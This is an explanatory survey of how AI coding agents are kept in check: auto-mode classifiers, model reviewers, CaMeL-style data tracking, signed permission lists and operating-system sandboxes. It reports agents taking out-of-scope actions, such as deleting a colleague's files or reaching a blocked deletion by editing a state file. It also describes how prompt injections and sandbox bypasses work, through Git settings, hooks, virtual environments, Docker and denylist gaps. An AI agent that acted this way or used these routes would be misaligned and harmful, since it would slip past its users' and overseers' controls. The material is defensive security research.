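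If auto mode missed 17% of those oversteps, about five tasks in 100 would still include one. Independent tests suggest that the real figure could be much higher for ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, in which the goal was clear but its limits were not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused those tasks with newer software. The results depend heavily on the test:

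| Test of auto mode | Actions tested | Harmful or out-of-scope actions that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks | 253, including authorised ones | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same tasks, later version | 24 | 54% |

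Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. But when the usual delete command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3%.

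Yang and colleagues traced most of the remaining problem to requests that left limits unstated. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well. The benchmark counts this as out of scope, but the user never said whose files to delete. Across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

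When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and it blocked far fewer legitimate actions. (The 67% comes from a repeat of the same 24 decisions, as the classifier's answers vary from run to run.) All three agents then repeated the tasks with the rules included, and none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Stating the job's limits in the request was thus more effective than the checkers, though this only covers limits the user thinks to mention.

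### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026, and its current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. The case for the change rests on a comparison with what users do. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment with paid testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

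Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a model did the grading.

Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen it. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. Later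 that month, an outside researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four out of five attempts with each attack he tried, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

The comparison with inattentive users supports the new default, but attentive review and sandboxing are also options. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It has also described the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Yet auto mode is now on by default and the sandbox is off, so in a new session a model and some fixed rules screen generated code, but no operating-system limit restricts what the code can reach once it runs.

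*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. It also describes users who combine auto mode with stricter controls. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when Claude is working on production systems. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright and let the classifier judge the rest.

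### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex also uses a model as a reviewer, but commands that stay inside its sandbox run without review. When Codex tries to do something the sandbox forbids, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer also receives the results of earlier actions and can look up missing facts. This gives it more context but exposes it to any hostile text in those results.

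*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

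In OpenAI's tests, auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It did much worse on the ambiguous tasks, where Yang and colleagues found that it approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions. The Trajectory Labs evaluation also included Codex, and 5.83% of attacks succeeded with auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. Those figures are for a July version that OpenAI has since replaced.

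Trębacz and colleagues caution that auto-review offers no guarantee, and that their own testers misled it into approving commands. Auto-review also cannot stop harm inside the sandbox, such as deleting project files. But the sandbox still limits what an action can reach when the reviewer does not check it. Claude Code can work in a similar way if the user turns on both auto mode and the sandbox.

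### Code that ran before the trust dialog

When a developer opens a folder for the first time, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that took effect before the developer answered.

In Anthropic's clearest example, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's proposed changes. The project's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before it displayed the trust dialog, so the hook ran before the developer had agreed to anything. The model was not involved, and no approval prompt or classifier could have stopped the hook.

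Rashidi describes two flaws of this kind. CVE-2025-59536 (severity 8.8 out of 10) affected versions before 1.0.111 and let code from an untrusted project run before the user accepted the trust dialog. CVE-2026-21852 (severity 7.5), fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted the project. Both attacks required the developer to start Claude Code in a folder that an attacker controlled, which is ordinary when reviewing a stranger's code.

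The trust dialog was the boundary that failed. Both flaws were bypasses, because Claude Code, a trusted program on the host, acted on the attacker's files. Turning on the sandbox would not contain a hostile hook, since hooks run outside it.

Anthropic fixed the flaws by having Claude Code read and act on a project's settings only after the user accepts the dialog. Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like an incoming request from the internet. The fix doesn't protect users who accept the dialog without reading it, which the habits that cause approval fatigue may lead them to do.

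### The phishing exercise

In Anthropic's internal phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs because the user's own prompt told it to send them. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have sent them too.

Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should refuse even on request, including sending secrets to an outside service. The user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves to go ahead. This rule fits the exercise, but the classifier still has to detect the leak, and the first version missed 5.7% of artificial leaks.

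Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would reliably have stopped the attack. Restricting file access could have kept the credentials folder out of reach, and restricting network access could have blocked the transfer regardless of anyone's intent. Either restriction alone would have prevented this leak.

The sandbox's default settings would have given weaker protection. They let commands read most of the computer, so a command could have opened the credentials file. The network limit would have stopped the transfer, but in manual mode Claude Code would have prompted the employee to allow or refuse the new address, and an employee who thought the task was routine might have allowed it. An administrator can remove that prompt by automatically blocking all unlisted domains. Users can also deny sandboxed commands access to particular credential files, but they need a separate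 permission rule to stop Claude's own file-reading tool from opening them.

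## Tool-call checks inside generated programs

A developer or auto mode's classifier reviewing a program before it runs has to predict what it will do. The host can avoid some of that guesswork by checking the program's function calls as it runs. If the code has no direct access to files, the network or a shell, it can affect the outside world only by calling functions that the host provides. With each call, the host receives the function's name and actual arguments, as it would with an ordinary tool call. For example, a reviewer reading the program sees only a variable for the invoice email's recipient, but the host receives the actual address when the program calls `send_email`.

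### Pausing at each call

Anthropic builds this kind of check into programmatic tool calling. Claude writes a Python program that runs in a sandboxed container. When the program calls one of the developer's functions, it pauses, and the developer's application receives the function's name, the arguments and a label identifying the program that made the call. The application runs the function or returns an error, and the program resumes.

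If the developer provides functions for listing the invoice folder, reading the settings, reading one invoice and sending an email, the application receives the same 43 calls as when the model made them one at a time. It can allow every read in that folder and ask the user to approve only the email, which avoids 42 prompts.

The pause lets the application check each call, but the developer has to write the check. Anthropic's strict mode, which holds arguments to the declared format, does not work for calls from programs, so the application must validate those arguments itself. Developers can also mark a function for Claude to call only directly. Anthropic describes this setting as guidance for the model, so an application that depends on it should also inspect the label on each call.

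Human approval has a time limit. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the waiting call fails inside the program, and Claude typically retries it. A manager who comes back from lunch to approve the invoice email would find the request had expired.

### Functions in place of a network

Varda and Pai describe a similar design from Cloudflare in *Code Mode*. The agent software converts the tools of every connected Model Context Protocol server into functions in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with declared types. The model gets a single tool, which runs code that calls those functions. Cloudflare runs each program in a new isolate, a separate JavaScript runtime that starts in a few milliseconds, and discards the isolate afterwards.

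Inside the isolate, JavaScript's usual functions for reaching the internet raise errors. For each connected server, the program instead receives a binding, an object whose functions pass every call to the agent software outside the isolate. That software holds the access keys and adds them to the requests it forwards.

Varda and Pai prefer bindings to network filters because a filter often cannot identify the traffic a job legitimately needs. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox, for example, checks the hostname a program tries to contact, whereas a binding can show that the program is trying to send a particular message to a particular person.

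The keys stay secret only if nothing passes them back to the program, and Cloudflare's documentation warns developers to keep credentials out of the results that tools return. It also states that "Code execution does not replace authorization". The isolate ensures that calls go through the host, but developers have to build permissions and approvals into the functions themselves. That advice matters more now that Cloudflare (2026) turns Code Mode on by default in the portals companies use to manage their agents' tools.

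Checks are also harder to write for broader functions. In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, Carey introduces a server that gives generated code access to the company's entire API. The code makes requests through one general function, and Cloudflare keeps the credentials outside the code. The host must therefore inspect each request to tell whether the program is reading a list or deleting a service.

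Both designs show the host what a program is about to do, but not where the values in the call came from. If `send_email` receives an unfamiliar address, the host cannot determine whether it came from the user, the settings file or text that a stranger hid in an invoice.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", records that history. The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 to separate planning from reading untrusted text.

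One model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available functions. It writes the whole program before any file or email is opened. A second model, the reader, processes untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount or an address. The program stores that value in a variable, and the planner never receives it.

A custom interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted form of Python. Like the smolagents interpreter, it walks the syntax tree one node at a time, but it also records which values each new value depends on. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tags, called capabilities, that the interpreter attaches to each value. These are sources, which record where the value came from, and readers, which record who may see it.

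When the program combines two values, *a* and *b*, into a third, *c*, the tags combine as follows:

sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

A value computed from two others is tagged with all of their sources, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Before each call to an outside function, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

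Separating the planner from the reader also helps privacy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that extracting data is easier than planning, so the reader can be a smaller model on the user's own machine. The company that runs the planner then never receives the contents of the user's files.

### An attacker's address in an invoice

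For the invoice job, CaMeL's planner might write a program like this one, simplified here:

```python
address = ask_reader("What is the accounts department's address?",
                     read_settings(), EmailAddress)

total = 0
for name in list_invoices():
    total += ask_reader("What is the amount due?",
                        read_invoice(name), float)

send_email(to=address,
           subject="Invoice total",
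           body=f"Total: {total:,.2f}")
```

The function `ask_reader` passes text to the reader, which must answer in the stated format. Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the seventeenth invoice, telling the agent to email the total to an outside address. The planner finished the program before anything opened that invoice, so the instruction cannot add a step. The reader sees the instruction and may obey it, but the interpreter accepts only a number here, so the attacker can falsify the amount but cannot change who receives the email.

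Separating the two models stops that attack, but it is not enough if the task itself takes the address from an invoice. Suppose the user had asked the agent to email the total to the accounts address printed on the latest invoice. The program would use the reader to get the address, and the hidden text could supply the attacker's instead. Every step would run as planned, and the total would go to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in the original dual-LLM pattern, and CaMeL's tags and policies address it.

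A policy for sending email might look like this:

```python
def check_send_email(to, body):
    if not is_trusted(to):
        return Denied("The recipient comes from an untrusted source.")
    if not can_read(to, body):
        return Denied("The recipient may not see this content.")
    return Allowed()
```

The attacker's address has the invoice among its sources, so the first test fails and the interpreter blocks the email. It can do this without detecting that the hidden text is an attack or that the address looks odd. A legitimate address taken from the same invoice would also fail.

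A policy that trusts only what the user typed would also block the email to the accounts department in the original job, because that address comes from the settings file. With CaMeL, someone has to decide which files to trust. The firm could write an exception for the settings file, but the invoice total would then be only as safe as that file.

### The loss in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of this research uses, contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It also has 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

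Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two attacks succeeded in their evaluation. In one, the agent only quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's text, which the benchmark's string matching counted as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed.

Other groups have since run CaMeL, and most found that it completed far fewer tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on all 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and also ran the attacks. Garby and colleagues tested the banking tasks three times each. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) added newly written attacks because a recent model resisted every older attack in its sample without any defence.

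| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues: all ordinary tasks | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| *SecureClaw*: adapted code, full benchmark | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues: banking, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | None in completed runs |
| *The Devil is in the Context*: new attacks | 27.5% | 2.5%, against 17.5% undefended |

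The models, policies and software versions all differ, so these results do not show a decline from 77%. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the model's program did not do what the user had asked. A planner that cannot look at the data has to guess what the data contains, so it needs more foresight than an ordinary agent.

CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks that several agents do together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran it with no policies, so the loss came entirely from having to plan in advance. They also had to describe the exact format of every function's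 result, because the planner must write code to handle results it has never seen.

Policies also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed about twice as many tasks with its policies off, but some attacks then succeeded. Most of the protection did not depend on policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the program for the user's task would never contain the call that the attacker needed. Policies matter for the other 47, where a program written for the user's task could also carry out the attack.

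Strong models have also become harder to attack, even without CaMeL. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no defence, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. On that evidence, CaMeL prevents few attacks on a strong model and makes it complete many fewer tasks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in larger tests. CaMeL separates planning from reading, so its protection does not depend on the attack being familiar.

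Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the lost tasks depends on the job. PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5% of the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, three times CaMeL's rate, but completed 90% of tasks. A company might accept that rate for an agent that sorts newsletters but not for one that moves money.

### Where the tracking fails

Some attacks exploit the choices that a plan leaves open. Suppose the invoice program emails the finance director whenever an invoice contains the word "urgent", and the accounts department otherwise. An attacker who writes "urgent" on an invoice chooses the recipient without adding any step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a web browser, where a fake cookie notice could trigger a branch that the planner had written for real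 ones.

The planner can also write a program that lets untrusted data choose which tools to call. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In tests by Garby and colleagues, the planner wrote a program that could turn whatever the file said into calls to any of the agent's tools. With policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent, even though the planner had never read the file. Separating the two models did not prevent this attack, but turning on the policies blocked it.

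Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in the tracking itself. The first is that CaMeL updates tags only along the branch that runs, so it can miss a secret revealed by a variable that the program leaves unchanged. The second is in the ordinary Python code outside the interpreter that retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so each retry can reveal more of that data. To exploit either gap, an attacker needs a program with a suitable structure, which is hard to arrange without influencing the planner. Garby and colleagues propose a new language, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking prevents such leaks.

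Security is weaker still when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of agents, each running CaMeL, in which a coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The coordinator received an instruction hidden in the database as untrusted data, but then included the summary containing it in a written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

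The failure occurred in the message between the agents, which carried text without its tags. In the repaired version, the written request may not depend on any tool's output, and untrusted values travel separately with their tags. Across the five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the repair. On the industrial benchmark, the repair reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

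### Checking the program as a whole

A CaMeL policy checks each call separately. It can require a trusted recipient but has no natural way to require that the program send exactly one email, or that it get approval before a later step. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks such rules before the program starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states and examines every path between them. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries again.

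CaMeLoT can check a program before it runs because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes constructs such as arbitrary `while` loops. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a permitted loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. But a rejected program has done nothing yet, whereas checks at each call may stop a program halfway.

Nikolaou and colleagues tried seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, such as one that disconnected a computer without human approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often it matters.

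Other replies to CaMeL object to its choice of language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is hard to analyse, because types can change as the program runs and errors can redirect it, and proposes a purpose-built language with simple conditions and bounded loops. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which has the model write in Scala, whose compiler can reject a program that would send classified data somewhere it should not go. The agent may read results as it works, with no separate planner. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, and the only attack counted as a success was another quoted hotel review.

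### Fixed rules for each call

A host can enforce useful rules without tracking data. The Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed list of what it may do, with limits such as a maximum payment or a set of approved recipients. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) defines the check as a function that takes a tool call, a passport and a set of rules, and returns a decision and a signed record. The same inputs always give the same decision, and the call does not go ahead if the checking service is unavailable. The median decision time is 53 milliseconds.

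Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. None of the 879 attempts under a strict policy succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

The comparison is less informative than it seems because the permissive policy allowed payments to anyone and the strict policy allowed none. The 74.6% is roughly how often people persuaded the model to do something that no rule forbade, while the strict policy would have stopped every honest customer too. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a later study, calls a zero of this kind "structural rather than empirical".

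A fairer test in that study replayed the contest's attacks against 14 models under policies that allowed payments to some recipients. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. With it, none of 69,297 did, while 25,370 still made a permitted payment. Most of the 140 involved forged messages that made it look as if a tool had already approved the recipient. The forgeries could not affect the check because it compared the actual recipient with the list of permitted recipients, without using the conversation.

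The guarantee holds only if the agent software calls the check before every action, the checking program works as specified, and the signing keys stay secret. The check also considers each call separately, so an agent could split a forbidden payment into several small ones. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system, though the data from the later study are public. Both studies cover payments in a simulated bank, and Uchibeke cautions that the results provide no evidence about agents that run code.

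In the invoice job, a passport that lists the accounts department as the only permitted recipient would block the attacker's address just as CaMeL would, with a much simpler mechanism. CaMeL's tracking is more useful when nobody can list the recipients in advance.

### Writing the rules

Someone still has to write the policies, which may be the hardest part. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address the author's mistakes. Such mistakes are common. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, of which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

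Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users must write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

When a policy neither allows nor blocks a tool call, the system can ask the user. This brings back approval fatigue, but CaMeL could make each question more informative. A prompt showing that an address came from the seventeenth invoice gives the user a better reason to refuse than one that shows only the address.

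Garby and colleagues let the planner settle some of these cases itself by marking a particular untrusted value as trusted in the program. With this option, their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tags could not have distinguished an honest bill from a forged one, since both would have come from the same file. The same problem would arise if an agent were asked to pay each invoice into the account printed on it.

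### Shell commands and clicks

All these checks depend on functions whose names and arguments show what a call will do. Foerster and colleagues found that agents that operate a computer through its screen lack such functions. A call to `click(x, y)` might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position, so a policy has little information for judging it. Foerster's team ran CaMeL without policies, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

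A general shell poses the same problem, because each command is a small program. The Open Agent Passport can check Claude Code's shell commands before they run, but Uchibeke cites a warning from NVIDIA that such "application-level controls are insufficient", because the application cannot monitor what happens once a command starts another process. CaMeL's tags have a similar limit. They describe values inside its interpreter, so a shell command that copies an invoice into another file does not copy the invoice's tags.

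Developers can replace the shell with narrower functions when an agent has a predictable job, such as totalling invoices. A coding agent has to install packages, run unfamiliar tests and start other programs. Developers can't list all of these actions in advance, so the operating system still has to limit what the agent's commands can reach. For such an agent, checked functions are most useful for actions that affect things outside the sandbox, such as sending an email or publishing a release.

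## Sandbox bypasses in four coding assistants

An operating-system sandbox limits what a coding agent's commands can reach, but the agent shares the project folder with programs that run outside the sandbox. A code editor, for example, looks for the project's copy of Python, uses the version-control program Git to check which files have changed, and runs tasks listed in settings files. An agent that can write those files may be able to make the editor do things the agent itself is not allowed to do.

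In July 2026, the security company Pillar published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), which describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding assistants: OpenAI's Codex, the AI code editor Cursor, Google's terminal assistant Gemini CLI, and Google's code editor Antigravity. Despite the title, most of the seven were bypasses rather than escapes. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or treated it as safe. The attacks typically begin with a prompt injection, for instance in a project's README file or in a comment in someone else's code.

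Pillar sells software that monitors what other programs do with the files an agent writes, so it has a commercial interest in showing that sandboxes are not enough. (In November 2026 it announced that Vanta, a compliance software company, would acquire it.) But the vendors confirmed most of its findings, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* mentions that another security company, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier in the year.

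### How the vendors responded

| Product | Way around the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS features that a denylist did not cover | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor ran later | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Cursor | A Python program that an editor extension ran | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
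| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook in the project's settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command approved by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Requests to Docker's background service | Three different answers, described below |

Cursor released version 3.0 on 2 April 2026, more than three months before Pillar published its findings. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reports that the same release fixed two other sandbox flaws that Cato AI Labs had found, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

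Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity reports because it considered the attacks difficult to carry out. The attacks depend on social engineering, or on a developer trusting a project that contains hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw, though it praised one report as "of exceptional quality".

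As Google says, the attack requires the developer to open a malicious project. But developers often open unfamiliar projects to try out a library or review a stranger's changes, and Anthropic fixed its trust-dialog flaws even though they also required the developer to open a malicious project.

### A denylist that missed part of macOS

Antigravity's macOS sandbox uses Seatbelt, as Claude Code's does, but its rules allow every operation they don't specifically block. Pillar found operating-system features that the rules didn't block and used them to run code outside the sandbox. This was the closest of the seven to a true sandbox escape, because the gap was in the sandbox's own rules.

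Cohen and colleagues argue that a list like this will always be incomplete. macOS offers many local services and ways of launching programs, and some of them are dangerous only in combination. An agent can also try one feature after another until something works.

The fix is to deny everything by default and then allow what the agent needs. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already did this, and Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* that all three blocked the escape that worked in Antigravity.

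### A permitted file that the editor runs

Python projects often keep their own copy of Python, called a virtual environment, in the project folder. Cursor comes with an extension that searches for these environments and runs the copy of Python in each one to check its version. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) records that, on macOS, an agent in Cursor's Auto-Run Sandbox mode could replace that copy with a malicious program. The extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox, with all the user's privileges.

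```text
Hidden instruction in a README or a dependency
      |
      v
AGENT (inside the sandbox)
writes a file in the project folder, as it is allowed to
      |
      |   CHECK A: block the write, or ask the user, if other
      |            programs might run the file
      v
EDITOR EXTENSION (outside the sandbox)
finds the file while looking for Python
      |
      |   CHECK B: do not run programs found in the project
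      |            unless the user agrees
      v
HOST
runs the file with the user's privileges
          CHECK C: run it inside the agent's sandbox instead
```

Cursor had none of these checks before version 3.1.2. The sandbox allowed the write because a coding agent must be able to change the project, and the user saw nothing unusual.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that check A fails if it only stops the agent from writing to folders with the usual names for virtual environments. The extension recognises an environment by the files inside it, so an attacker can choose another folder name. Lisichkin proposes either protecting the files that make up an environment, wherever they are, or turning off the automatic search, which is a form of check B.

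Cursor had a similar problem with Git, whose settings can name programs for Git to run. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which an agent could write to poorly protected Git settings, and Git would later run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5. But Git allows its data folder to have a nonstandard name, and Pillar used this to get past Cursor's path rules. The bypass worked until version 3.0.0.

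The same Git feature also made Codex vulnerable, in a different way. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592*, Codex collected information about a project without turning off a Git setting that names a helper program. A hostile project could therefore run its own helper outside the sandbox with no approval prompt. An ordinary Git download does not copy this setting, so the attacker would have to deliver the project folder in some other way.

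The hook flaw had the same cause. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) explains that Cursor could run hooks from a project's Claude settings file when the agent finished its turn, without specifically asking the user. Unlike in the Claude Code flaws, the agent could also create the hook itself long after the user opened the project, so a trust dialog at the start would not have been enough.

### Commands judged safe by name

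Codex skipped the approval prompt for an allowlist of safe commands, including `git show`, which normally just displays a past change. With certain options, however, it can write files or start other programs. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex checked only the names of four such Git commands and ignored their arguments. The approval rule failed because it let through commands that should have needed a person's consent.

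Since version 0.95.0, Codex has inspected a command's arguments and any settings they override, and it asks for approval if the command could do more than read. OpenAI later narrowed the rule again. Backslash Security, a security vendor, lists an April 2026 fix that stopped Codex from automatically approving Git commands that switch to a different folder.

Even a full check of a command's arguments can miss an attack if an earlier command has changed the environment. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a flaw in Cursor that Pillar disclosed in January 2026. Cursor ran a few built-in shell commands without approval even though they were not on the user's allowlist. These commands could silently change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. A developer might then approve an ordinary Git command and unknowingly run the attacker's code. Cursor patched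 the flaw in version 2.3.

Problems with command checks are widespread. The slides for *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat conference talk, list 26 command-injection reports across 16 coding tools. Seven of the reports received CVE numbers. In one example, Gemini CLI recognised the harmless command at the start of a line but missed the program launched after it.

### What 1,709 denylists failed to block

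Many developers also write denylists of commands that an agent must never run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), which Rashidi cites, studied such lists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. One list had six rules to stop the agent from displaying files that hold environment variables, which often include passwords. The rules blocked the usual commands for displaying text but not ordinary commands for copying and comparing files, which can also display text.

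Chen and Lin built ShellSieve to find such gaps. It asks a language model which commands could perform a given operation, runs each suggestion in a sandbox, and checks the result. To test whether a command can read a file, it puts a random marker in the file and looks for the marker in the command's output. If a suggestion fails, the model gets up to five attempts to correct it. The study took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could easily afford the same search.

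Chen and Lin call a denylist fragile for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation but leaves another available:

fragility rate = lists that block the operation incompletely ÷ lists that block it at all

They calculated this rate for seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owner. It ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%. These figures are probably too low, since the model may not have generated every command. The study did not cover network operations.

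Adding the missing commands would be a lot of work. On a standard Debian Linux system, lists meant to block reading were missing 217 commands on average, though lists meant to block permission changes were missing only three. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing. So were commands with several uses, perhaps because developers want to keep the harmless uses available. A typical command that could do several of the seven operations got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for a command that could do only one.

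Claude Code's auto mode uses a built-in list of interpreters to decide which standing rules to suspend. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing tool that can also start a shell, and they reported the gap to Anthropic.

In their rates, Chen and Lin assume that anyone who blocks one way of deleting a file wants to block them all. Some developers may only want to prevent a common accident, which a short denylist can do. Chen and Lin also assume an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes, and a denylist offers very little protection against that attacker.

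### Docker's background service

Docker runs containers through a background service that has full administrator rights on the system where it runs. Other programs send it requests through a local connection point called a socket. A sandbox restricts the agent's own process but not what this service does at the agent's request. Pillar's researchers had a sandboxed agent request a container with special privileges from Docker. From inside that container, they could read and change the user's home directory without the agent's own process breaking the sandbox's rules on writing files.

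In Cursor, the attack worked on macOS in Auto-Run Sandbox mode if the user had installed Docker Desktop and a related developer tool, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026). Lisichkin adds that the user had to turn on network access for the agent.

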